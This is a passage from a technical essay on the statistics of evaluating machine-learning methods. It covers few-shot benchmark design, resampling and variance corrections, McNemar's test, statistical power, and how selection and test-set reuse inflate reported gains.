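This is equivalent to a formula that Lafargue and colleagues derive. They note that its quantities are hard to estimate on real data, but the mini-ImageNet results above allow a rough calculation. If V is computed from a standard deviation of 9 points for one shot and 6 for five shots, the best number of queries per class is about 2 for one shot and between 6 and 7 for five shots. Lafargue and colleagues tried many sizes on real datasets and found that the best values were about 1 query for one shot, 5 for five shots and 7 for ten shots. These values didn't depend on the size of the dataset, which agrees with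 the formula because M drops out.

The customary 15 queries are therefore wasteful on small datasets, especially with one shot. With the same rough figures, cutting the queries from 15 to 1 narrows a one-shot interval by about 22%, but cutting them from 15 to 5 narrows a five-shot interval by only about 7%. On DTD, the smaller five-shot tasks raise the number of tasks from 8 to 16. Across all the comparisons, the best task sizes raised the number of conclusive paired ones only from 94 to 97.

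The best task size is different when computing time is scarcer than data. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) designed a few-shot benchmark for language tasks. Adapting a model to each task took about 95 seconds and each test example took less than one second, so it made sense to test each adapted model on many examples. They simulated evaluations with different numbers of tasks and test examples, keeping total computing time the same, and chose 90 tasks with about 470 test examples each.

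The simulations also showed that 95% intervals needed more than 60 tasks to contain the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Earlier work on language models had often used 1, 5 or 10 tasks. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, an interval from five tasks with the usual multiplier of 1.96 contains the true average only about 88% of the time. Accuracy varies as much between language tasks as between image tasks. On tasks made from HuffPost news headlines, Bragg and colleagues' model averaged 65.9% with one shot, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points between tasks. With five shots it averaged 77.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points.

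### Too few test classes

Few-shot methods are supposed to work on classes they have never seen, but many benchmarks test them on only 20 such classes. Mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes can form 15,504 different sets of five, but sampling more tasks from these sets doesn't test a method on any classes beyond those 20.

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of test classes affects which system scores higher. They took two trained systems whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 ImageNet classes, drew 100 random sets of 20 of those classes, and compared the systems on each set using 20,000 tasks. The system that was weaker over all 120 classes scored higher on 15% of the sets. They repeated the experiment with other pairs of systems and a larger set of classes.

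| Classes in the larger set | Test classes drawn | True gap (points) | Wrong system ahead | Gap overstated by more than 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 552 | 20 | 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 552 | 20 | 1.0 | 10% | 12% |
| 552 | 160 | 0.5 | 0% | 7% |

If the measured gaps follow a bell curve, a wrong order in 20% of sets implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the true gap. With 20,000 tasks per set, hardly any of this variation comes from sampling tasks, so a closed interval would miss nearly all of it.

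With 160 test classes, as in the larger benchmark tiered-ImageNet, the order was never wrong in a hundred sets. That many sets can't rule out an error rate of about 3%, though, and sets of 160 drawn from 552 classes overlap considerably, which makes them agree more. Setlur and colleagues recommend using benchmarks with many test classes alongside the small ones, and note that some published improvements are smaller than one point.

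Open intervals only partly solve this. Lafargue and colleagues treat both the classes and the images as random draws, but their disjoint tasks still reuse classes. DTD's 840 test images, at 120 per texture, cover only seven textures, so any two five-class tasks share at least three of them. The ±4.50 interval therefore describes accuracy on new photographs of much the same textures, and could be too narrow for textures in general.

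Tuning has the same weakness, because it uses a small set of validation classes that differ from the test classes. Setlur and colleagues saved versions of four methods during training on FC-100, another benchmark with 20 validation and 20 test classes. For each method, the version that did best on the validation classes scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower on the test classes than the version that did best on the test classes. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the best version on the test classes was partly lucky.

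The ranking of methods can also depend on whether the test classes are new. On mini-ImageNet's new classes, MetaOptNet-SVM beat prototypical networks, a nearest-centroid method, by 1.5 points. On shoe-sorting tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, prototypical networks won by 3.6 points with only 50 training tasks. A benchmark result on new classes therefore may not carry over to an application where the classes stay the same.

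### Drawing examples for pretrained models

Much recent few-shot work adapts CLIP, which can classify a photograph without labelled examples by comparing it with the written class names. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports that CLIP without examples averages 64.1% accuracy over 11 datasets and reaches 44.4% on DTD. This starting point is the same whichever examples researchers draw, so the adapted model probably depends less on them.

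Studies of this kind usually train on a few images from every class and test on the whole test set. That reduces test-set noise, but each repetition covers all the classes, and researchers tend to run only a few. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* averages over three seeds, while *DEFTS* (2026), which uses 12 datasets, averages over ten. If results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three runs, compared with 0.7 with ten.

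It isn't always clear what a seed changes. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) uses three seeds, which can affect the choice of training images, the starting values, the training order and the random changes made to images. Whether a seed affects all of these depends on which files the program has already stored. If the training images stay the same, as in Gwilliam and colleagues' bird experiment, the spread between seeds leaves out the effect of which images were drawn. Some of the paper's summaries also pool 21 results from different datasets and seeds. The paper warns that the standard deviation of these results shouldn't be read as variation between seeds, since they come from mostly different problems.

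*Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) reports a method that beat an older one on DTD by 2.1 points with one seed and 0.8 points with another. Two runs are too few to establish an improvement here, because the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from about −7 to +10 points. The paper calls this limited evidence.

Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt, without training. The examples act as the training set, and different ones can lead to different answers. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of automatic tracing of software requirements, drew prompt examples at random with five seeds and ran each set five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The study therefore chose examples systematically instead of at random.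 This may well improve accuracy, but the choice is then part of the method, and the method's result still depends on the labelled examples available.

*Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how much a model's output depends on the prompt examples. For each of 200 questions, it draws 50 pairs of independent example sets and compares the probabilities the model gives each possible answer under the two sets. It then looks for the smallest number of examples at which these probabilities stay within a fixed tolerance of each other in at least 90% of cases. The method needs no correct answers, so researchers can use it before they have a labelled test set. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer with every set of examples, and its accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change from one set to another.

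## Dividing labelled data between training and testing

Few-shot researchers can draw hundreds of small training sets because they start from a large collection of labelled images. Most people with a small dataset have only one pool of labelled examples, and they can't train on the examples they keep for testing. If the pool has N examples, then n + m = N, and the choice of n affects both terms in the variance of a score. A larger test set lowers test-set noise but leaves a smaller training set, which usually lowers the method's accuracy and increases training-set variation.

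The table applies this to a hypothetical method and a pool of 60 examples, the size of the Beef dataset. The example assumes that as the training set grows from 10 to 50 examples, expected accuracy rises from 80% to 92% and the standard deviation of A(S) falls from 8 percentage points to 2.

| Training examples | Test examples | Expected accuracy (%) | Test-set noise (points) | Training-set variation (points) | Total (points) |
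|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 92 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

The even split gives the most precise score, but each row estimates accuracy at a different training size. Someone who will eventually train on all 60 examples wants the accuracy at n = 60, which is probably a little above 92%. On average, the score from 30 training examples is at least two points below that, and the score from ten is at least 12 points below.

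The split between training and testing matters much less when there is a lot of labelled data. ImageNet's validation images are under 4% of its publicly labelled images, but there are enough of them to measure accuracy precisely.

### The dispute over fixed splits

The curators of the UCR archive fixed one split per dataset so that others could reproduce results exactly. Dau and colleagues explain this by imagining that they had recommended five-fold cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the data into five equal parts, tests on each part after training on the other four, and averages the five scores. Someone who re-implemented a published algorithm and got a slightly lower average would not know whether the cause was a different random division or a bug. With a fixed split and a method that has no randomness, any difference indicates a problem, as it did with the rounding discrepancy.

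They describe the single split as a minimum check, and say that researchers were always free to pool the two files and do something more rigorous. But Bagnall and colleagues, whose comparison is discussed below, found that nearly all published evaluations used the single split.

Gay and Lemaire object that a single split is a poor basis for comparing methods unless the dataset is large and representative, because one method may beat another only on that split. They also object that many of the datasets use too little of their data for training. The training share ranges from 1.6% to 81% and is below 34% in 35 of the 85 datasets, whereas researchers in other fields commonly train on about two thirds. They accept that labels are expensive in some applications, but the archive's data is already labelled, so they see little reason to withhold most of it from training.

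The objection to the split sizes seems weaker than the objection to using a single draw. A biologist with 16 labelled algae wants to know how well methods work with 16, and the other 306 algae in DiatomSizeReduction make it possible to measure this. Training on two thirds of the pool would instead show how well methods work with about 215. But one draw of 16 isn't enough, because the score depends heavily on which 16 algae are drawn.

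A fixed public test file also makes it easy to tune a method to the test data, deliberately or not. In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) re-implemented 18 published algorithms and could not match the published accuracy of one of them, SAXVSM. Its reported error on the Beef dataset was 3.3%, or one mistake in 30, far lower than any other algorithm's. After examining the code and writing to its author, they concluded that the published settings had apparently been optimised on the test data.

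### Resampling at the original sizes

Bagnall and colleagues replaced the archive's single splits with 100 resamples of each of the 85 datasets. Each resample randomly divides the pooled data into training and test sets of the original sizes, and the result for a dataset is the average test accuracy across resamples. A later comparison in the same series used 30 resamples. When Bagnall and colleagues repeated the rounding experiment with resampling, data with six and eight decimal places no longer gave significantly different results on any dataset.

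Dau and colleagues give four rules for resampling the archive:

- The archive's own split is the first resample.
- Every algorithm gets the same resamples.
- Each resample keeps the original training and test sizes.
- Each resample keeps the class proportions.

The first rule lets readers check a new result against older ones, and the second makes paired comparisons possible. The first and last rules can conflict because some original splits don't preserve class proportions, but one split in 100 hardly affects an average.

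Gay and Lemaire grant that this gives a better idea of how methods perform, but it leaves the training sets as small as before. If examples from the old test file may now enter the training set, they ask why one shouldn't use ten-fold cross-validation, or repeat it ten times with different divisions. Doing so would test the methods with much more training data. On DiatomSizeReduction, ten-fold cross-validation trains on about 290 algae instead of 16, and the method that does better at one size may not do better at the other. Gay and Lemaire themselves cite an example from Wang and colleagues, who found that a nearest-neighbour rule does better with dynamic time warping than with point-by-point distance when the training set is small, but that the two perform similarly with a few hundred or a few thousand training examples.

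Random resampling is invalid when examples come in groups that the original split kept whole. In the archive's alcohol data, it would put recordings of the same bottle in both the training and test sets. Researchers can still resample such data by moving whole bottles if they know which recording came from which bottle, but a small number of bottles can be divided in only a few ways.

### Why the average stops improving

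The average of many resamples is a better estimate than one split, but all the resamples come from the same pool. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, analyse what this does to the variance. For an average over R resamples, it is

σ²/R + τ(R − 1)/R

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two resamples, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. This is the formula for repeated runs that share a training set, with τ in place of ρσ², so the variance levels off at τ as R grows.

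If many laboratories each collected their own pool of N examples and averaged their results over every possible split of that pool, their averages would still differ because some pools contain easier or more informative examples than others. When each resample is an independent random division, τ is exactly the variance of those averages. More resampling within one laboratory does not reduce it.

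Nobody with a single pool can observe τ, so Nadeau and Bengio make a guess. They suppose that a method's result on a test example depends on that example and on the training size, but not on which training examples the method saw. This describes a perfectly stable method. Every example in the pool then has a fixed result, right or wrong, and a resample merely averages the results of m of them. Averaging over all resamples gives the share of right answers in the whole pool, which has variance A(1 − A)/N. A single split has variance A(1 − A)/m. The ratio of the two is the correlation between resamples:

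τ/σ² = m/N = m/(n + m)

For a stable method, then, averaging over unlimited resamples gives the same standard error as testing on the entire pool. This considerably eases the trade-off between training and testing. Suppose a stable method has a true accuracy of 90% on Beef's 60 spectra, and each split uses 54 for training and 6 for testing. The accuracy from one split has a standard error of 12.2 points. Averaging over 30 splits reduces this to 4.4 points, not far above the 3.9 points from testing on all 60, and the method still trains on 54 spectra each time. This takes 30 training runs instead of one.

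### Estimating the variance from one pool

Dividing the sample variance s² of R resampled scores by R underestimates the variance of their average. The resamples draw on the same labelled data, so their scores are positively correlated and lie closer together than independent scores would. The expected value of s² is therefore σ² − τ rather than σ², where σ² is the variance of a single score and τ is the covariance between two scores.

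Suppose ten resamples have a standard deviation of 2 points. That spread would be typical if σ² were 4 and τ were 0, giving the average a standard error of 0.6 points, but also if σ² were 29 and τ were 25, giving a standard error of 5.0 points. The ten scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

The results on individual test examples carry more information, but not enough to guarantee an unbiased estimate of the variance. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of that variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. Eve and colleagues report that, for random resamples, a similar result by Nadeau and Bengio rules out every unbiased estimator built from sums, squares and products of the individual test results. Variance can still be estimated from one pool, but any such estimate rests on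 an assumption about the method or the data that may be wrong.

The corrected resampled t-test rests on the stability guess. Dividing the variance of the average by the expected value of s² gives 1/R + τ/(σ² − τ), and with the guess for τ this becomes

1/R + m/n

The test therefore multiplies s² by 1/R + m/n, instead of by 1/R as in the ordinary t-test. The square root of the product is the standard error of the average. In a comparison of two methods, the scores are the differences between their accuracies on each resample.

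Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction on a letter-recognition problem. They drew 500 pools of 300 examples from a collection of 20,000 and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour rule that they had weakened to match the tree's accuracy. A test at the 10% level should wrongly report a difference in about 10% of pools. The uncorrected test did so far more often, while the corrected one stayed close to 10%. Using more than 15 resamples did little to improve the corrected test's ability to detect real differences.

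### When the training set is much smaller than the test set

The training sets in those simulations were five or nine times as large as the test sets. In much of the UCR archive the test sets are larger than the training sets, and the correction grows quickly as the share of data used for training falls. The table gives the multiplier for 30 resamples and the ratio of the corrected standard error to the uncorrected one.

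| Split | n | m | 1/R + m/n | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% training, 10% testing | any | n/9 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| FordA (2018 release) | 3,601 | 1,320 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| Beef | 30 | 30 | 1.03 | 5.6 |
| StarLightCurves | 1,000 | 8,236 | 8.3 | 16 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 16 | 306 | 19.2 | 24 |

For a stable method, even the last row is correct. Two random test sets of 306 algae out of 322 share about 291, so the resamples test on nearly the same algae and their scores barely differ. The spread of those scores reflects only about a twentieth of the variance, and the multiplier of 19 restores the rest.

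But no method is likely to be stable with 16 training examples. Two random training sets of that size share fewer than one alga on average, so they are almost independent, and the variation they cause averages out over the resamples. The correction treats that variation as if only a twentieth of it were visible.

The figures invented earlier for a dataset of this shape, an expected accuracy of 90% and a standard deviation of A(S) of 5 points, show how far off this can be. Test-set noise has a variance of 2.9 squared points on one split, and nearly all of it remains after averaging because the pool is only slightly larger than one test set. Training-set variation has a variance of 25 squared points. Averaging over 30 resamples reduces this to about 0.8, plus at most 5% of the 25 for the slight overlap between training sets. The true standard error of the average is then about 2 points, ignoring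 weaker links between one split's training set and another's test set. The resamples would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, from which the uncorrected formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points and the corrected formula gives 22. The corrected formula assumes that the correlation between resamples is 0.95, when in this example it is between 0.10 and 0.14.

When the training set is much larger than the test set, the guessed correlation can be too low. At a 90/10 split, two training sets share 90% of their examples. If a method is sensitive to its training data, a lucky pool produces good classifiers in every resample, and the scores are more strongly correlated than the guessed 0.1. Eve and colleagues observe that the shared variance in raw scores comes mostly from classifier quality varying with the pool. Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge that their correction can be too large or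 too small, though in their simulations it was about right or slightly cautious at 90/10.

They also propose a more cautious method that doesn't use the guess. It divides the pool into two random halves, runs the resampling procedure on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two averages. Because the halves share no examples, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a pool half the size. Repeating it with 5 to 10 different halvings makes the estimate more stable but multiplies the computation by the same number. The smaller pool usually requires a smaller training set too, but not for DiatomSizeReduction, where each half would have 161 algae, enough to train on 16 and test on 145. With the invented figures, the method would give a standard error between 2.5 and 3 points, which is slightly above the true 2 but much closer to it than 22.

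### How far repeated splits help

Under the stability guess, the first few splits give most of the benefit of resampling. With a fifth of the data for testing, five splits bring the variance to within a factor of two of its lower limit, which fits the common practice of using five. Yet Eve and colleagues cite systematic reviews covering 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation.

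They tested the guess by measuring what they call the sample gain. A sample gain of 5 means that the average over several splits is as precise as a single split with five times as many test examples. Measuring it takes far more labelled data than a small benchmark has, so they used large datasets and repeatedly drew a small pool from each to simulate having little data. They split each pool many times, with 20% for testing, and compared each classifier's test score with its score on a very large separate set, which stood in for its true accuracy.

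In simulations with 1,000 training examples, they used a task of predicting a number and measured squared error instead of accuracy. A perfectly stable method would have a gain of

R / (1 + 0.2(R − 1))

which is 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200, and never reaches 5. Ridge regression, a restrained form of linear regression, had gains of 4.1 and 4.8. ExtraTrees, which averages many randomised decision trees, had 4.3 and 4.9. The guess describes these two almost perfectly. But a small neural network reached a gain of 10 after 200 splits, and a regression on 50 randomly generated features reached 15.

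The two methods with the larger gains draw new random weights or features at every fit, so classifiers from different splits make different mistakes on the same test example. After 20 splits, each example has been in about four test sets. Averaging these results reduces the noise from individual classifiers' mistakes if the classifiers often disagree about the example, but the extra tests add nothing if they always agree.

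The gains were also large on real data. Eve and colleagues trained image networks to detect cancer in patches of lymph-node scans and fine-tuned three language models to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. After 20 splits, the gain reached about 11 in the best case.

The gain of 11 measures only the reduction in test-set noise, because the calculation subtracts each classifier's own true accuracy first. It leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of training set. Every training set contains 80% of the pool, so much of that variation is common to all the splits and averaging doesn't remove it. For small pools and unstable methods, the estimate of a method's expected accuracy, which is what most papers want to report, could therefore improve considerably less than the gain suggests.

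The number of worthwhile splits depends on the method, and Eve and colleagues offer a way to estimate it after three splits. For each pair of splits, they calculate the correlation between the two classifiers' losses on the examples that both splits tested, then multiply it by the share of data used for testing. The average over pairs is the redundancy, ω, and the gain from R splits is roughly R/(1 + (R − 1)ω). In 36 combinations of network, training size and measure on the lymph-node scans, the rank correlation between redundancy and gain was −0.90. Redundancy from a single run predicts the gain less well. In 243 simulated settings set aside to test this, the correlation was −0.65 after three splits and −0.73 after five. Still, none of the third of settings with the highest redundancy reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits, so high redundancy is a fair reason to stop.

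In simulations with 5 to 100 labelled examples, repeated splitting gained less at the smallest sizes, although going from 5 splits to 20 still increased the gain for every method, by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. Eve and colleagues attribute the lower gains to examples that are in the test set of one split and the training set of another. With only a handful of labels, each example strongly affects every classifier trained on it, so the scores from different splits depend on each other more. The redundancy also becomes unreliable below about 20 labels, because two splits then have too few test examples in common.

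### When single splits favour the wrong method

Eve and colleagues also examined whether using more splits ranked two methods correctly. They fine-tuned BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar language model trained on many languages, on 3,000 Yelp reviews, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Averaged over all the training runs, BERT was slightly more accurate on the large separate set. With a single split, however, XLM-RoBERTa came out ahead in roughly 70% to 85% of experiments, because it usually scored a little higher. Its training occasionally failed, and the very low scores from those runs pulled its average below BERT's.

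A single split gave the correct order of the averages in 24% of experiments. Enlarging the test set did not help, giving the correct order in at most 18%, because a precise score for one ordinary run does not reflect the occasional failure. Averaging 20 splits gave the correct order in 56%, a clear improvement, but with 50 experiments the 95% Wilson interval runs from 42% to 69%, so the true rate may be 50% or lower.

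It is debatable whether BERT is the better method here. It has the higher expected accuracy, which includes failed runs, but someone who restarts fine-tuning after a failed run would probably do better with XLM-RoBERTa. If restarting is part of the method, a benchmark should also restart failed runs, using only the training data to detect them.

More splits also do little to show that a difference between methods is real. When Eve and colleagues ran significance tests within single cross-validation runs, the averages ranked the methods correctly far more often than the tests detected the true differences, and adding splits did not change this at their sample sizes.

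## When a gap between two methods on one benchmark means something

Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it scores higher than an older one on the same benchmark, and conclude that it is better. This conclusion depends on three assumptions: the gap is too large to be test-set noise, it would remain with a different training set, and nobody picked the new method because of its score on this test set. The published accuracies alone rarely show whether these assumptions are true.

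Suppose an old method's classifier correctly labels 272 of the 306 test algae in DiatomSizeReduction (88.9%), and a new method's classifier correctly labels 278 (90.8%). The gap is six algae, or about two percentage points.

### Two classifiers on the same examples

Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the scores were independent, their variances would add, and the gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. But both classifiers labelled the same algae. A test set with many easy algae raises both scores and hardly changes the gap, so the gap's standard error is usually less than 2.4 points.

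A paired comparison works with the differences instead. Give each test example a +1 if only the new classifier gets it right, a −1 if only the old one does, and a 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the gap, δ. Their squares are 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the average square is the disagreement rate, d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

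SE(δ) = √( (d − δ²) / m )

If the two classifiers disagree on 6% of the algae, the standard error is √((0.06 − 0.0004)/306), or 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the gap is about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the old classifier could still be better.

Pairing helps because classifiers tend to fail on the same examples. If two classifiers were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of examples, and the paired formula would give 2.4 points again.

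### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for such a gap comes from the psychologist Quinn McNemar. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave formulas for comparing two percentages measured on the same cases. The test ignores every example on which the classifiers have the same result. If their true accuracies are equal, each remaining example is as likely to favour one classifier as the other, like a coin toss. With g for the number that only the new classifier gets right and l for the number that only the old one gets right, the test statistic is

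(g − l)² / (g + l)

McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the two classifiers' wins, divided by the number of disagreements. If the classifiers are equally accurate, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the example, the new classifier wins 12 of the 18 disagreements and loses 6, so the statistic is 6²/18 = 2. Eighteen coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time, so a lead of six algae is weak evidence that the new classifier is better. It would have to win 14 of the 18 disagreements to reach the 5% level.

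The 3.84 threshold is an approximation. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) advises using it only when there are at least 25 disagreements, and calculating the coin-toss probability exactly when there are fewer. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too cautious and favour a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p test gives 17% here instead of 24%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

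The two accuracies alone don't determine the result of the test. If the new classifier got six more algae right and made no new mistakes, all six disagreements would be in its favour. Six coin tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time, so the same 88.9% and 90.8% would differ significantly. Readers of a results table can't tell these cases apart. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, therefore ask researchers to release their trained models, or leaderboards to publish each model's predictions on the validation data.

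### The smallest gap a test set can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of test sets to clear that bar. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, uses this to approximate the smallest detectable gap as

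2.80 × √( d / m )

The table gives the result in percentage points for three disagreement rates. The last is the rate for unrelated mistakes at 90% accuracy.

| Benchmark | m | d = 3% | d = 6% | d = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiatomSizeReduction | 306 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| A test set of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 5,794 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| StarLightCurves | 8,236 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
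| ImageNet (validation images) | 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Beef is missing because the formula doesn't work for it. A gap can't be larger than the disagreement rate, and a 6% rate on 30 test spectra gives only about two disagreements. The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six, all favoring the same method, so no gap under 20 points can be significant on Beef, including the lead of 21 correct against 19 in the opening example.

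A non-significant result on a small test set is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* makes this point about comparisons on 200 questions. If the true gap is below about 70% of the value in the table, the test will miss it more often than detect it.

Significant results from small test sets also exaggerate the true gap, as Card and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the true gap on DiatomSizeReduction is one point and the disagreement rate is 6%. Only measured gaps above about 2.7 points are significant, so every significant result in favour of the better classifier shows at least about 2.7 times its true lead. Only about 11% of test sets would give a significant result, and about one in thirty of those would favour the worse classifier. If researchers publish only significant comparisons, most published gaps will be inflated.

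### Would the gap survive another training set?

McNemar's test compares two trained classifiers, but most researchers want to compare the methods that produced them. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, notes that the test uses a single training set, so it can't measure how much the result depends on that set or on the seed. He advises using it only when you believe this variation is small.

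With 16 training algae, the difference in accuracy between two methods probably varies considerably from one training set to another. Suppose two methods have the same expected accuracy, the difference between their true accuracies has a standard deviation of 5 points across training sets, and their classifiers disagree on 10% of algae. McNemar's test on 306 test algae would then give a significant result in about half of all experiments. Most of these results would reflect a real difference between the two classifiers, but the winner would depend on which 16 algae were in the training set. With a test set 100 times larger, the result would be significant about 94% of the time. More test examples make the comparison of the classifiers more certain but don't help to compare the methods.

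Averaging several seeds doesn't solve this either, because all the runs share one training set. The remedy is to retrain both methods on several training sets. For methods fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommends dividing the data in half, training on each half and testing on the other, and doing this for five different divisions. In his experiments this was slightly better than McNemar's test at detecting real differences, but each method trains on only half the data. The corrected resampled t-test allows larger training sets. For methods that can be run only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, because it was the only test he tried that kept false alarms acceptably rare in that case.

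### The probability of outperforming

With enough repetitions, the difference between almost any two methods becomes statistically significant, even when it is too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that also considers the size of the difference. A researcher runs both methods on many random splits of the data, with new seeds each time, and calculates the share of splits on which the new method scores higher. This share estimates the probability that the new method will outperform the old one in a single run, and it is about 50% for equally good methods.

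They then bootstrap the pairs of scores to get a confidence interval for the share. They count the new method as better if the lower end of the interval is above 50%, which makes the result significant, and the upper end is above 75%, which they call meaningful. The second condition is lenient, because it requires only that a share above 75% is still plausible. A method that wins 33 of 50 splits has an interval of roughly 53% to 79%, so it would pass even though its best estimate is 66%.

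To compare this with common practice, they simulated pairs of methods using the variation measured on their five tasks, and applied three rules. The table gives approximate error rates, where an improvement counts as real if one method's true probability of outperforming the other is at least 75%.

| Rule | Reports an improvement when there is none | Misses a real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | 10% | 75% |
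| Compare averages over 50 splits, requiring a fixed minimum gap | under 5% | 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 splits | 5% | 30% |

Comparing averages does badly in the table because of the minimum gap it requires, which Bouthillier and colleagues set at about two standard deviations of a single score to match the average published improvement. A t-test on the same averages would do better because its threshold shrinks as the number of runs grows. The table is therefore stronger evidence against fixed thresholds than against comparing averages.

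If the differences between the two methods' scores follow a normal distribution, the 75% threshold corresponds to an average gap of about 0.67 standard deviations of those differences. Whether two methods meet it therefore depends partly on the benchmark. If the true gap is one point of accuracy and the differences have a standard deviation of two points, the better method has a 69% probability of scoring higher, which is below the threshold. If a larger test set cuts the standard deviation to one point, the same gap gives a probability of 84%, which is above it.

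The criterion can also disagree with expected accuracy. In Eve and colleagues' Yelp experiment, it would favour XLM-RoBERTa, which won on most individual splits, although BERT had the higher average.

Bouthillier and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover models that researchers can't retrain, such as those sold through an online interface. For these models, only the test data vary, so a paired test on the test examples is appropriate.

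### Picking the winner by its test score

Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher scores each once on the 306 test algae. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the methods' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 3.2 points, too high, so the researcher would report an accuracy of about 93%.

Real methods share many mistakes, which reduces this bias. Luck that all the methods share, such as an easy test set, raises every score without favouring any method. The bias comes from the part of each score that varies separately. For equally accurate methods, that part has variance d/2m, half the variance of the gap between two of them, so its standard deviation is √(d/2m). The table shows how far the best score exceeds that method's true accuracy on average.

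| Methods tried | m = 306, unrelated mistakes (points) | m = 306, 6% disagreement (points) | m = 50,000, unrelated mistakes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.34 |

If a researcher tries 20 variants of a method on the test set and reports the best one, it will typically show an improvement of nearly two points over the baseline, even if none of the variants is truly better and the methods disagree on only 6% of examples. The gap in the algae example is about the same size.

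McNemar's test doesn't protect against this unless it accounts for the number of attempts. Each test of an equally good variant has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favoring it, so with 20 independent tests the chance of at least one such error is about 40%. Sharing a baseline makes the tests less independent and lowers this chance somewhat. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons and 18 disagreements, the new classifier would need to win 16 of the disagreements instead of 14. Few readers can apply this correction, because papers seldom report how many variants were tried.

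The same bias affects public rankings. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising the 75% threshold when there are many entrants, but admit that such corrections become very strict. With hundreds of entrants, they say, the choice of winner is partly arbitrary, because another test set might have changed the order.

### Tuning on very few examples

The proper way to choose between variants is to compare them on validation data and use the test set once, but a small benchmark may have hardly any validation data.

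Dau and colleagues describe how this affects their own baseline, dynamic time warping. Its warping window limits how far one series may stretch to match another. To choose the window, they classify each training series using all the others, repeat this for every candidate window, and keep the window with the fewest errors, taking the smallest if several tie. This usually works well. On some datasets, all with very small training sets, training error was a poor guide to test error, and the chosen window was not the best one.

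Suppose two hyperparameter settings have true accuracies of 90% and 87%, disagree on 6% of examples, and are compared on 16 validation examples. The better setting wins about 44% of the time, ties about 44% of the time, and loses about 12% of the time. With so few examples, the tie-breaking rule therefore often decides which setting is chosen. This affects a method with many settings more than one with few, so the ranking of two methods at n = 16 can reflect how much tuning each needs.

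Unequal effort is a related problem. Dau and colleagues argue that many papers that beat the time-warping baseline may attribute their gains to the wrong cause. Smoothing the data, using more than one neighbour, or choosing the window more carefully often improves the baseline, and in many cases these simple changes would close most or all of the gap. If researchers spent weeks tuning their own method and left the baseline untuned, a statistically solid gap shows that the tuned program is better than the untuned one, but not that the new idea made the difference.

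### Reusing one test set many times

Popular benchmarks accumulate thousands of scores over the years, and researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. In theory, this can inflate scores far more than picking the best of a fixed list of methods. For example, suppose someone submits random labels for a two-class test set of 20 examples, then reverses every label if the score is below 50%. This raises the average score from 50% to 58.8%, even though the person has learned nothing about how to label new examples.

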